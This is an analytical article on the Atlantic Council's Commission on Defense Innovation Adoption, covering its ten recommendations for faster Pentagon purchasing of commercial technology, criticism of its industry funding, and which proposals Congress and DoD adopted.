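# The Atlantic Council's Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption: reception, legislative uptake and criticism

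## What did the commission propose, and who was behind it?

The Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption was a panel of former officials, investors and technology executives that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran from 2022 to 2024. It sought ways for the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since September 2025, to buy and field commercial technology faster. It was a private body, and neither Congress nor DoD had to act on its advice. The co-chairs were Mark Esper, defense secretary in 2019 and 2020, and Deborah Lee James, a former secretary of the Air Force.

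The Atlantic Council (2022) announced the panel on 21 June 2022 as "Breaking and Remaking the US Defense Innovation System" and promised a roadmap in 2023. Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani's *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report* (2023) followed on 12 April 2023 with ten recommendations. A final version with a broader set of reforms was expected that September. The final report, McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues' *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024), came out on 16 January 2024 with the same ten recommendations. Its new material was eight case studies of fast buying inside DoD and a list of steps that Congress and DoD had taken by November 2023.

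Esper and James wrote in their foreword that the United States has an "innovation adoption problem", not an innovation problem. American companies and laboratories lead in artificial intelligence, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) and quantum technology, they wrote, but DoD struggles to find these technologies, buy them and get them to troops. The report traces this to rules dating from when DoD was the world's largest funder of research. By 2020 the federal government paid for less than 20 percent of American research and development. Over roughly the decade to 2020, the number of companies supplying DoD fell by 40 percent. DoD spends billions of dollars a year on research and prototypes, but few prototypes lead to a production contract. People in the field call this gap the "valley of death". It is hardest on nontraditional defense contractors, which are companies, often start-ups,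 that have done little business under DoD's full contracting rules.

### The ten recommendations

McNamara and colleagues attached a responsible party and some measure of success to each recommendation. (FY24 is fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023.)

| No. | Recommendation | Who would act | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run five capability portfolios | Congress, or DoD's acquisition chief by memo | Five chosen by end of 2023, working by end of 2024 |
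| 2 | Merge small budget lines | DoD acquisition executives and appropriations staff | At least 200 fewer lines a year for three years |
| 3 | Loosen the rules on moving money | Appropriations committees | New wording alongside the FY24 appropriations act |
| 4 | Elevate the Defense Innovation Unit | Congress and DoD | Within six months of enactment |
| 5 | Draw in private capital | Congress, the Small Business Administration and DoD | More production contracts for new vendors |
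| 6 | Make defense work attractive to technology companies | Congress and DoD | Ten nontraditional contractors with contracts above $50 million |
| 7 | Shorten budget documents | DoD's comptroller and its data and AI office | In time for the FY26 budget request |
| 8 | Fund technology that succeeds in exercises | Congress | $250 million in FY24 |
| 9 | Copy the Space Development Agency | DoD and Congress | First systems in the field by FY27 |
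| 10 | Modernize the requirements process | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the services | New system by September 2024 |

Breaking Defense's *Congress should give Pentagon more flexibility in buying, budgeting, report urges* (2023) counts nine of the ten recommendations as needing at least some action from Congress. Two laws govern defense spending each year, and different committees write them. The armed services committees draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and authorizes spending. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains, the NDAA does not provide budget authority, the legal power to commit money. The appropriations committees write the defense appropriations act, which does. So Congress can create a program in the NDAA and then not fund it. The joint explanatory statement that the appropriators publish with their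 act contains the detailed limits on moving money. Recommendations 2 and 3 were therefore requests to the appropriators.

### Budget flexibility

DoD buys its equipment through more than 1,000 separate programs, each with its own requirements, budget and contracts. Recommendation 1 would let five program executive officers (PEOs), the officials in charge of groups of related programs, run their programs as a capability portfolio, so that money could move from a weak project to a promising one. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and one defense agency would each pick a PEO. Each PEO would negotiate with appropriations staff to merge at least the smallest 20 percent of the portfolio's budget lines. Congress would give each portfolio at least $20 million a year for three years, or at least $300 million across all five, to pay for staff and analytic tools.

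Recommendation 2 would merge budget lines across DoD in the same way. The investment budget had more than 1,700 lines, and a chart in the PDF edition of the interim report, by Lofgren and colleagues, shows nearly 700 of them under $20 million. Their model was Special Operations Command, which went from 29 research lines in FY12 to 13 in FY23, while the average line grew from $17.1 million to $63.3 million.

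The third recommendation is the most technical of the ten, and the reports include an example of how it would work. In it, one program cannot yet spend its procurement money because its development has run late, while another could build its weapon sooner with more money. The service's leaders want to move $50 million from the first to the second.

Moving money like this within one account is called reprogramming. Under the rules in force when the interim report appeared, DoD could do it alone only up to $10 million or 20 percent of the budget line, whichever was less, so moving $50 million would exceed the limit for a line of any size. DoD's comptroller, its chief financial officer, has to send Congress a request, usually as part of a monthly batch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority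 party) of the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees, eight people in all, must then approve the request before the money can move.

The commission's version would keep the cap but change the process for moving amounts above it. DoD would notify Congress, which would have thirty days to ask for a briefing or reject the move. In a Defense One opinion article, *Want More Pentagon Innovation?* (2023), Esper and James wrote that DoD would go ahead if no lawmaker objected within thirty days. Breaking Defense instead described notice after the fact, with thirty days for Congress to move the money back. On either reading, the move would stand if Congress did nothing, whereas previously inaction had blocked it. Prior approval would remain for items that Congress had deleted or specifically cut, for money moved under DoD's general transfer authority, and for large new projects.

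As a fallback, the reports suggest keeping prior approval as it is and raising the caps to at least $40 million for research and $100 million for procurement. The $50 million in the example would then need no approval. Lofgren and colleagues defended those figures as the historical norms of $15 million and $40 million, adjusted for decades of inflation. The Congressional Research Service's table of past limits starts in 2003 and shows nothing above $20 million for procurement, so the $40 million norm would have to predate 2003.

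As of January 2026, the $50 million would still need prior approval. The explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* sets the cap at $15 million or 20 percent, whichever is less. Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported that appropriators turned down an Army request for a $50 million procurement threshold.

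For small programs, the 20 percent test is usually the tighter limit. With a $10 million cap, it sets the limit on any line smaller than $50 million, so a $20 million line can gain or lose only $4 million before Congress has to approve. The Section 809 Panel, an earlier advisory body that Congress set up to streamline defense buying, also complained that having many tiny lines keeps the thresholds artificially low. Recommendations 2 and 3 therefore belong together. If ten lines of $20 million became one line of $200 million, a manager could move money within it without any reprogramming, and could send a full $10 million elsewhere without congressional approval.

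In exchange, Congress would get shorter budget justification documents, which now run to tens of thousands of pages in formats that differ by service. Recommendation 7 would cut them to six-page program overviews with links to the details, and would give congressional staff a database they could query without waiting for DoD officials to answer.

### Buying from commercial firms

Half of the recommendations concern DoD's dealings with companies that are not its usual suppliers. Recommendation 4 would have the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD office that buys and adapts commercial technology, report directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. According to Breaking Defense, James noted at the launch that DoD had already acted to strengthen DIU the week before. Under the same recommendation, DIU would also tell program offices what is on the market and tell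 companies what the military needs. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, DIU uses a venture capital firm's background research on a vendor, discovers that some of the vendor's chip components come from China, and finds a replacement.

Recommendation 5 deals mostly with Small Business Innovation Research grants, a federal program for small companies. When the interim report was published, the program's rules excluded companies that were publicly traded or more than half backed by venture capital. The report recommended removing both restrictions, arguing that young software companies need investors' money to pay their engineers. It also recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps try an Air Force scheme for companies stuck between a prototype and a production contract. The scheme would use $15 million in grant money to attract $15 million from a military customer and up to $30 million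 from private investors.

The best-known number in recommendation 6 comes from its proposal to raise the threshold for cost accounting standards to at least $100 million. These federal rules govern how a contractor measures its costs and assigns them to government contracts, and the report called the expense of complying with such rules the biggest barrier to entry in defense. The recommendation would also shift money from research to production. Returning to the 1990–2019 split of 39 percent for research and 61 percent for production would add more than $20 billion for procurement. The reasoning is that a bigger production market would attract companies and their investors in a way that small research awards do not.

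Recommendation 8 calls for a bridge fund. DoD can take two to four years to write a requirement and find the money for a new technology, even when senior commanders agree after an exercise that it works and ask for it in quantity. Congress would set aside $250 million for up to five such technologies and allocate it within 180 days of the exercise.

Recommendation 9 is modeled on the Space Development Agency, a Space Force unit that quickly fields technology that is already available. Other parts of DoD would set up similar units, each with a leader committed to five years in the post and with legal protection that outlasts the political appointees above. In the report's example, the Navy would combine several offices for uncrewed vessels into one organization for autonomy.

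The final report's case studies are meant to show that some of this was already possible. The Navy's Task Force 59, in Bahrain, wanted sea drones to watch shipping lanes, but the acquisition process gave it no way to buy or rent them, so it paid companies for the data instead.

### Requirements

Before DoD could buy a major new system, it had to write requirements for it and get them approved through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The commission objected partly to the delay and partly to officials fixing requirements years in advance, before anyone knew what the market would offer.

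Under recommendation 10, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services would redesign the process so that requirements could change during development. Senior leaders would step in whenever a software requirement took more than six months to approve, or a hardware requirement more than twelve. Under recommendation 4, officials across DoD could confirm the military need for hundreds or even thousands of commercial products without going through JCIDS. As evidence that shorter documents can work, McNamara and colleagues cited a Navy information-technology office that replaced a five-hundred-page requirement with a ten-page one. They expected recommendation 10 to be among the hardest to carry out, along with those on private capital and budget documents, according to Federal News Network's coverage of the final report.

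### Members, sponsors and authors

By April 2023 the panel had fourteen commissioners, counting the co-chairs, and a separate list of ten "industry commissioners". Most of the fourteen were former officials, including Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary; Michèle Flournoy, once DoD's head of policy; Ellen Lord, who had run its acquisition office; and James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Four came from the investment firms Carlyle Group, Sands Capital, Insight Partners and Lux Capital. Some of the former officials also worked in investment. Esper, for instance, was a partner at the venture capital firm Red Cell Partners.

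Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, was the commission's "foundational sponsor". The interim report names nine others. Five were software and AI companies: Palantir, Primer AI, Rebellion Defense, Applied Intuition and Accrete AI. The rest were two government contractors, Peraton and ACT1 Federal, the investment firm Snowpoint Ventures, and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The ten industry commissioners came from these ten sponsors, one from each. Improbable, a simulation company, was a funder at the launch but was not listed in the interim report. The Atlantic Council's page for the commission later added Epirus, which makes microwave weapons for use against drones. Neither report gives the amounts they contributed.

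Whitney McNamara, Peter Modigliani, Matthew MacGregor and Eric Lofgren wrote the text, rather than the commissioners. McNamara worked at Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm. Modigliani and MacGregor worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government; MacGregor joined the project for the final report. Lofgren was a research fellow at George Mason University until February 2023, when he left the project to join the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, one of the two committees that draft the NDAA.

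Both reports carry a disclaimer that the analysis and recommendations belong to "the authors alone", that the commissioners, the sponsors and the Atlantic Council may hold other views, and that the commissioners took part in a personal capacity. Breaking Defense took the disclaimer to mean that Esper and James, who wrote only the foreword, did not necessarily endorse every item. A month later the two co-chairs wrote in Defense One that the commissioners had unanimously supported the interim report.

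## How did industry, the press and watchdogs respond?

On 23 June 2023, ten weeks after the interim report, thirteen technology executives and investors whose firms stood to gain from the commission's recommendations sent Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin an open letter urging him to adopt them. Eight worked for investment firms, including Founders Fund, Lux Capital, Kleiner Perkins and General Catalyst, and five for the technology companies Anduril, Palantir, Applied Intuition, Primer and Hermeus. According to Breaking Defense's *Venture capitalists, tech firms beg defense secretary to speed up innovation* (2023), Applied Intuition, which started out making software for self-driving cars, led the effort. The technology companies had a combined market value of at least $42 billion, and the investors managed at least $50 billion.

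### What the letter asked for

The signers endorsed all ten recommendations but singled out four, each of which would have helped firms like theirs. Breaking Defense described the four as "cherry-picked" from a much longer list.

Companies that sell to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wanted it to have more staff and money, which would make it a bigger customer for them. The Department of Defense (DoD) had already moved DIU directly under the secretary of defense. The companies also wanted DoD to look for an existing product before paying to develop its own.

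Their second request was for easier access to small-business research grants. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which advises government contractors, picked out the proposal to open these grants to companies with heavy venture capital backing. Its lawyers explained in *Venture Capital Firms and Non-Traditional Defense Technology Contractors Push for DoD Procurement* (2023) that investors could then put more money into a small company without risking its eligibility.

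To make defense work more attractive, the signers asked for more than $20 billion a year in extra procurement money, the largest sum they requested, along with looser cost accounting rules and faster security clearances. They also asked DoD to fix SAM.gov, the website where federal agencies advertise contracts. Ahmed Humayun of Applied Intuition told Breaking Defense that he had spent "an inordinate amount of my life" searching the site, and that getting a company on contract could take six years even when everything worked.

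Finally, they backed the $250 million bridge fund, which could bring companies like theirs production orders years sooner.

Austin could not have granted most of this alone, because Congress would have to provide both the procurement money and the bridge fund. Some of it already had support; Crowell & Moring noted that the day before the letter, the House Appropriations Committee had approved $1 billion for a DIU-managed portfolio of commercial technology.

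Five of the thirteen firms had a representative on the commission. Mark Brunner of Primer and Doug Philippone of Snowpoint Ventures were industry commissioners and signed the letter themselves. Palantir and Applied Intuition also had industry commissioners, and Lux Capital's co-founder Josh Wolfe was one of the fourteen main commissioners, but other executives signed for these three firms. The signers praised the "distinguished Commissioners" without mentioning these ties, although Primer disclosed Brunner's role a few days later in a blog post, *We Do Not Have an Innovation Problem, but an Innovation Adoption Problem* (2023). The letter is good evidence of what these firms wanted but weak evidence of support from outside the commission's circle.

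### The trade press

Trade reporters mostly described the reports without judging them. Inside Defense ran a short, neutral item on the interim report. MeriTalk (2024), which covers government technology, summarized the final report when it came out and noted that most of the recommendations needed at least some action from Congress.

Breaking Defense's coverage was more probing. Its reporter counted nine recommendations that depended on Congress, called some of the prescriptions "far from obvious" and predicted that the reforms would "likely be controversial". The article also noted that Lofgren's new job on the Senate Armed Services Committee staff put him in "prime position to nudge Congress". But Breaking Defense and MeriTalk quoted only people connected with the commission or the letter, so their readers heard little of the case against the proposals.

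### How much control should Congress keep?

The letter's four requests did not include the commission's proposals for budget flexibility. Most of the outside argument over budget flexibility concerns other people's proposals and does not name the commission.

Supporters' first argument is about timing. The Heritage Foundation's *Cumbersome Defense Reprogramming Process Hampers National Defense and Should Be Streamlined* pointed out before the commission existed that work on a defense budget begins about two years before Congress enacts it, so plans will inevitably need changing by the time the money arrives. Esper and James made much the same case in Defense One. A separate commission, created by Congress to study defense budgeting, reached a similar view in 2024. Its leaders, Hale and Lord, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the structure of budget accounts and the reprogramming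 process both needed to change. The two panels' agreement is less independent than it looks, because Ellen Lord sat on both.

The appropriators dispute the cause of the delays. In January 2026, according to Federal News Network, they argued that their subcommittees lose much of their time waiting for details that DoD should have sent with its requests. They also warned that moving money mid-year without enough oversight creates uncertainty for programs and their suppliers and can itself cause delays. They said they had seen no "quantitative analysis" that justified a change.

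Matt Vallone, a defense budget analyst who once worked in Congress, supports more flexible budgets but doubts that DoD can force Congress to grant them. In *Acquisition Reform vs. Congress*, Vallone (2025) described appropriators of both parties as defending a power the Constitution gives Congress. When the Air Force asked in its 2021 budget to consolidate about $955 million of research money into six budget lines, appropriators replied that such flexibility presumes trust between the two branches, and that "This presumption presently is false." Vallone also warned that Congress tends to narrow the executive branch's authority to move money when the executive stretches it, so an aggressive push could leave DoD with less flexibility than it has now. One compromise in the article, starting with small pilots, is close to the commission's first recommendation, a trial with five portfolios.

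The value of a thirty-day limit depends largely on what causes the delays, but Lofgren and colleagues gave no figures with recommendation 3 on how long requests take or who holds them up. If the appropriators are right, the limit would save time mainly by forcing Congress to decide before it has the details. The commission partly addressed this problem by offering lawmakers briefings and a database.

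A less noticed proposal could reduce Congress's control over new projects. Esper and James described a $20 million threshold for congressional approval that applied to a project's cost "for the entire effort". The commission wanted to count only the cost "for the fiscal year". A project costing $15 million a year for five years would then fall below the threshold, despite costing $75 million in all. Congress could object at the start or refuse to fund later years, but a later refusal would cancel a project that already had a contractor and a staff.

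### The Responsible Statecraft investigation

The sharpest criticism of the commission by name came in July 2023 from the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, is a think tank that itself argues for "military restraint and diplomacy", a phrase from *All Donors*, the institute's database of think-tank funding.

Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons firms, donors tied to industry-friendly Atlantic Council report* counted nine industry commissioners, all from companies that had given to the Atlantic Council the year before. Those gifts totaled between $810,000 and $1,625,000, or roughly $90,000 to $180,000 per company. Eight of the nine also sponsored the commission, and four also signed the letter to Austin. The overlap was slightly larger than the article suggests, since all ten industry commissioners came from sponsors. But the gifts were to the Atlantic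 Council as a whole, and the article does not establish how much of the money paid for the commission.

The magazine also found that commissioners had ties to Raytheon and SAIC, two large contractors that were Atlantic Council donors. Esper had been a Raytheon lobbyist and James an SAIC executive, and at least three other commissioners had served or were serving on Raytheon's board.

The magazine's objections to the recommendations were mostly about price. When DoD buys something with no market price, it often has to negotiate from the contractor's costs. Cost accounting standards make it harder for the contractor to include expenses from its other business in those costs. The higher threshold would exempt many large contracts from rules that, in the magazine's words, "keep contractors in check".

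Responsible Statecraft also objected to sole-source awards, which are made without competition. In the third and final phase of the small-business research program, a company can receive contracts of any size without competing for them. The commission wanted to send companies that did well in the first phase straight to the third. It proposed to relax requirements for both competition and cost records, which are two of the main ways a buyer can tell whether a price is fair.

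Lofgren and colleagues argued that DoD pays more because fewer companies compete for its business, and that looser accounting rules would bring in more bidders and push prices down. The argument is reasonable for contracts that several companies want, but it does not apply to sole-source awards, where there is only one bidder.

DoD's experience with another kind of flexible contract, other transaction agreements, suggests that the worry about price is serious. These agreements fall outside the standard contracting rules, and the commission wanted senior officials to "champion" them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) examines the wider push for commercial technology and does not name the commission. It reports that DoD made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. DoD's inspector general found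 in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements it had or what they were worth. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found problems with the data in September 2025. Frank Kendall, DoD's acquisition chief under President Obama, had encouraged the agreements in some cases but told the Bulletin that they carried "a potential for abuse", including contracts so poorly written that DoD could not hold the company to account. This does not prove that DoD overpaid, but it does mean that DoD relaxed its rules without keeping the records it would need to find out.

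Mark Thompson, an analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Responsible Statecraft that taking money from national security companies compromises a think tank's independence "despite protests to the contrary", and that there are so many reports of this kind "because that's where the money is". Thompson also questioned the premise, arguing that the United States had the technological advantage in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan and still did not win. This argument is weaker against the commission, whose main concern was deterring China, a rival with advanced technology of its own.

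### The Atlantic Council's reply

Richard Davidson, an Atlantic Council spokesperson, told the magazine that the organization was "proud" to have included industry. He said that getting new technology into DoD on time requires the "practical expertise" of people who have worked in the executive branch, Congress and companies. He added that the commissioners had offered insights, but the authors had "sole discretion" over the content and recommendations. In a second article, Responsible Statecraft (2023) quoted him as saying that the Council takes no positions on issues and that all donors agree to respect its intellectual independence.

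The first part of the reply is persuasive, because people who have tried to sell software to DoD know things about the process that an outsider would struggle to learn. The second part is incomplete. Esper and James had cited the commissioners' unanimous support as a reason to take the report seriously, so the commissioners' views mattered when the Council was promoting it. In the published remarks, Davidson did not explain whether sponsors saw drafts or how the authors handled disagreements with them.

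Responsible Statecraft also cited a 2014 case in which the Atlantic Council worked with FedEx to promote a trade deal that would have benefited the company. The resulting report closely resembled FedEx's own lobbying. This is evidence that the Council's work has matched a donor's interests before, though on a different subject and nine years earlier.

Questions about the Council's funding continued after the commission ended. In an Al Jazeera documentary, a reporter asked Mark Massa, a former member of the commission's staff, how the think tank separates its work from the interests of the weapons companies that fund it. Massa paused for ten seconds, then referred the reporter to the Council's independence policy, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tank staffer stumped when asked about arms industry funding*. The same article credits the Council with being open about its donors.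 The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) ranks the Council first for funding from Pentagon contractors in 2024, with $2.53 million, but the ranking can include only think tanks that disclose donors, and about 40 percent of those tracked disclose none.

### Do the conflicts of interest discredit the recommendations?

A recommendation that serves the sponsors' interests deserves close scrutiny, but those interests do not show that it is wrong. The Section 809 Panel, which had a different mandate, also recommended reforming the cost accounting standards, and the commission cited its work. Other commission proposals, such as shorter budget documents, offered the sponsors no obvious profit.

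Raytheon, which had ties to the commission, could have both lost and gained from its recommendations. Several would have brought the company new competitors, but established contractors would also have received some of the extra $20 billion for procurement. The five largest, including Raytheon (now RTX), receive about a third of the money DoD commits to contracts each year, according to the Bulletin. At the same share, they would together get nearly $7 billion of the new money.

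Responsible Statecraft's case is strongest on how the commission measured success. For recommendations 5 and 6, Lofgren and colleagues defined success mainly by more private investment, more new suppliers and more large contracts for nontraditional companies. They also hoped for more vendors competing for each contract, which is in some tension with their support for sole-source awards. None of their measures would track whether DoD was paying a fair price. The magazine did not estimate how much more DoD would pay under the looser rules.

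## Which recommendations became law or Pentagon policy?

The Navy's September 2023 choice of an office to try the portfolio model is the only government decision in the public record that cited the commission by name. Congress also passed one law that closely follows a recommendation, section 811 of the FY24 NDAA, on the requirements process. On most other recommendations, DoD and Congress did less than the commission wanted or acted on someone else's advice.

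The table compares the ten requests with what had happened by October 2024, the date of the Atlantic Council's progress slides, *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024). The last column grades the evidence that the commission had an effect. "Named" means the decision reportedly cited the commission. "Followed" means a similar measure came after the interim report of April 2023, which is weak evidence unless the details match too. "Other source" means the measure came before the report or someone else evidently prompted it. "Not enacted" means Congress turned down the request or never took it up.

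| No. | Request | What happened | Provision or decision | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five capability portfolios | The Navy began a pilot in one office, and a Marine Corps office joined | Navy decision, September 2023 | Named |
| 2 | Merge at least 200 budget lines a year | DoD agreed to review its budget lines | DoD order to adopt another commission's proposals, 2023 | Other source |
| 3 | Notify Congress of large money moves instead of seeking approval | Appropriators kept prior approval and raised the cap to $15 million | FY24 explanatory statement | Not enacted |
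| 4 | Put DIU under the deputy secretary | DoD put DIU under the secretary | DoD decision, April 2023 | Other source |
| 4 | Give DIU more resources | DIU's budget rose from $191 million to $983 million | FY24 appropriations act | Followed |
| 5 | Open small-business grants to more investor-backed firms and extend the Air Force's matching scheme | Several DoD agencies admitted firms with majority venture capital ownership; Congress asked for a briefing on the scheme | Agency decisions; FY24 NDAA | Followed |
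| 5 | Help young companies reach production | Congress dropped two Senate proposals | Senate sections 831 and 845 | Not enacted |
| 6 | Make defense work attractive to technology companies | At least three new commercial solutions openings a year; a study on commercial buying | FY24 NDAA: Senate section 805; enacted section 875 | Followed |
| 7 | Shorter budget documents | DoD agreed to a common format | DoD order to adopt another commission's proposals, 2023 | Other source |
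| 8 | A $250 million bridge fund | No separate fund; Congress dropped a related pilot | House section 851 | Not enacted |
| 9 | Units modeled on the Space Development Agency | The Navy created a Disruptive Capabilities Office | Navy decision, 2023 | Followed |
| 10 | A new requirements process | Congress ordered one by October 2025 | FY24 NDAA section 811 | Followed |

### The requirements law

Section 811 is the strongest evidence that the commission shaped a law. It orders DoD to set up a streamlined requirements process by 1 October 2025 under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom the commission also wanted in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), the section came from the Senate bill, and the House bill had no similar provision.

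The wording of Section 811 is very close to that of recommendation 10. The commission wanted DoD to "develop a career path, structure, and improved training for DoD requirements managers". The enacted text, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 811 ("Modernizing the Department of Defense requirements process")* (2023), requires "a formal career path, training, and structure for requirements managers". Both call for new "policies, guidance, and templates" online. Both would retire the DoD Architecture Framework, a standard format for describing how systems fit together, and rely more on the software interfaces through which programs exchange data. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have chosen such specific items independently.

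Congress did not adopt the commission's six-month or twelve-month limit after which senior leaders must step in, and it gave DoD about a year longer than the commission had proposed.

The most likely connection is Lofgren, who had joined the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff a few months before the committee drafted its bill. But it is unclear who wrote the section, and another author, Peter Modigliani, had also worked with congressional staff on acquisition reform, according to his biography in the final report. If one of the authors brought the text to the committee, the commission's ideas became law, but the published report may not have persuaded anyone. Lofgren might have proposed the same changes without the commission.

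### The Navy's portfolio pilot

McNamara and colleagues reported that the Navy's acquisition chief, "citing this commission", made the Program Executive Office for Integrated Warfare Systems the Navy's pilot for portfolio management, but they did not reproduce the document containing the citation. Defense News' *Navy pilot program seeks rapid development and better funding approach* (2023) describes the pilot at length without mentioning the commission, so the claim that the acquisition chief cited it rests on the commission's own account. The claim is still plausible, because the Navy could easily have denied it if it were false and the pilot resembles recommendation 1.

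Rear Admiral Seiko Okano, who ran the office, set up a team to ask sailors about their problems and look for existing technology that could solve them. One early problem was that the fleet wanted more launchers for the SM-6, a missile that can hit aircraft, ships and incoming missiles. Okano's office put launch cells in a shipping container, installed them on the littoral combat ship Savannah with a software version of the Aegis combat system, and tested them successfully in October 2023. Okano told Defense News that the work took months and would have taken years without the pilot. But McNamara and colleagues write that the Navy designated the office only that September, so much of the work probably began earlier.

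The budget part of recommendation 1 was harder, because the Navy could change how Okano's office was managed on its own authority but needed Congress to change the budget lines. The office had 169 weapon systems and nearly 100 budget lines, which officials had drawn up two or three years in advance. Okano wanted something like one pot of money for all missiles and another for all sensors, so that the office could buy more SM-6s when another program fell behind. In December 2023 the office did not have this, and it expected to spend another year or two working out a budget structure that DoD and Congress could accept.

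The commission had wanted five portfolios. The Department of the Navy supplied one, and a Marine Corps office took part. Okano was also talking to weapons offices in the Army and Air Force, but thought the model might not suit offices that buy large ships.

### The Defense Innovation Unit

DoD moved DIU directly under the secretary of defense the week before the commission's interim report came out, but the final report lists the move among actions "following publication of the commission's interim report and engagement with key stakeholders".

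Before publication, the commission interviewed more than sixty people in DoD, industry and Congress, and some of them could have passed on the idea of changing DIU's reporting line. There is no evidence that any did, and DoD could have thought of it without the commission. AIP's *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform* notes that DIU had reported to the secretary from 2016 to 2018, so Lloyd Austin was restoring an old arrangement. The commission had instead recommended putting DIU under the deputy secretary.

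There is a stronger case that the commission influenced DIU's budget. House appropriators proposed $1 billion for DIU to pay for a "hedge portfolio" of commercial drones, satellites and communications equipment, which, according to AIP, they wanted to compensate for risks in DoD's existing weapons. C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* reported that the final act of March 2024 gave DIU $983 million, about five times its budget the year before. Defense Daily's *House Defense Appropriators Again Generous With Funding Recommendation For DIU* gives a lower figure, $946.5 million, against a DoD request of $104.7 million.

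DIU got nearly all the money, but House and Senate negotiators replaced the language on the hedge portfolio. They also removed a requirement that each service appoint a lead official for buying from nontraditional companies. Instead, each service had to pick an office with experience working with commercial partners, and DIU had to tell Congress what staff, infrastructure and legal powers it would need.

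The commission had asked Congress to give DIU the "necessary staffing and resources", without proposing a sum. Others lobbied for the House plan more directly. The final report mentions an industry letter, organized by the Silicon Valley Defense Group, that supported the hedge portfolio. McNamara and colleagues listed parts of this single House proposal as progress on three recommendations (4, 8 and 9). The Atlantic Council's slides of October 2024 did the same, and still gave the House's figure of $1 billion, although Congress had enacted something else seven months earlier.

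### Proposals that Congress dropped

The final report's list of progress includes many proposals from the House and Senate versions of the FY24 NDAA. The list dates from November 2023, before the two chambers had agreed on a text. The president signed the law on 22 December, more than three weeks before the report came out, but the list was not updated.

The October 2024 slides mark two proposals "Not in final bill". One would have extended a pilot program that helps small companies move from research grants to production. The other would have created a $20 million pilot for public-private partnerships to speed up the production of advanced military technology. The House had a proposal similar to the second. Wifcon's *Legislative Proposals Not Adopted*, a copy of the negotiators' explanations, confirms that neither was adopted.

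Negotiators dropped two more proposals from the final report's list, and the slides omit both. One, a Senate pilot, would have let DoD use financial instruments to support investment in the defense industry. The other, a House pilot, would have used repeated competitions to buy "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough to lose in combat. It was the closest thing in either NDAA bill to the commission's bridge fund. The negotiators gave no reasons for dropping any of the four proposals.

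The Senate bill required DoD to create at least three new commercial solutions openings a year, in which DoD describes a problem and invites companies to propose commercial products that would solve it. This requirement appears to have become law. The slides list it as part of the NDAA, and it does not appear where it would be expected in the negotiators' list of dropped proposals. But it is only loosely connected to the commission. DoD had had permanent authority to use these openings since the FY22 NDAA, and the commission had asked for better training and a senior official to promote them, not a minimum number.

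The final report also overstated a related Senate provision, section 806, which it described as calling for "reduction of barriers for commercial products and services". According to the Congressional Research Service, both the Senate proposal and the enacted version, section 875, only required DoD to study whether it should treat the products and services it buys as commercial by default.

### The other commission

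On the budget recommendations, the Atlantic Council commission mostly pointed to the work of a separate commission. Congress had created that body in the FY22 NDAA to study Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), DoD's process for planning and spending money. The PPBE commission's 2023 interim report recommended merging budget lines and putting budget documents in a common format. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks then ordered DoD to adopt every proposal it could carry out immediately.

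McNamara and colleagues listed that order as progress on their recommendations 2, 3 and 7, but Hicks was responding to the PPBE commission. Lord was a member of both panels, so ideas could have passed between them in either direction. Their agreement does not show that the Atlantic Council's report had any effect.

The Atlantic Council commission overstated this evidence most on reprogramming. According to the final report, the PPBE commission had considered several options and wanted more views from Congress and DoD. McNamara and colleagues added that the PPBE commission's interim report mentioned reprogramming 215 times. By October 2024, the Atlantic Council's slides presented this as "Recommended by PPBE Commission Interim Report".

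Congress, meanwhile, had raised the cap modestly. The FY24 explanatory statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), increased it from $10 million to $15 million for all the main types of account. DoD still needed prior approval above that amount. The new cap was far below the commission's fallback figures and, for procurement, below the 2019 limit of $20 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's table of past limits.

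### How many recommendations succeeded?

According to the final report, DoD or Congress had carried out six of the ten recommendations "fully or in part" by November 2023. The report does not identify the six, but it lists actions under all ten, some very slight, such as a House hearing and an official's praise for the Space Development Agency.

Neither the NDAA nor the appropriations act for FY24 had passed by then, so the count must rest mainly on DoD's own actions. One way to reach six is to count the Navy pilot, the Navy's Disruptive Capabilities Office, DIU's elevation, the opening of grants to venture-backed companies, and the two orders on budget lines and budget documents. But the budget orders came from the PPBE commission's work, and DIU was elevated before the interim report. The final report also acknowledges elsewhere that DoD had yet to modernize its budget documents. That leaves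 three partial successes, and the report gives no date for the change to the grants.

The count was also too early to include section 811, the commission's best result. The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption tracker* (2024) is more careful than the final report, describing many of the government's actions as "consistent with" the recommendations, which is true and does not imply that the commission caused them.

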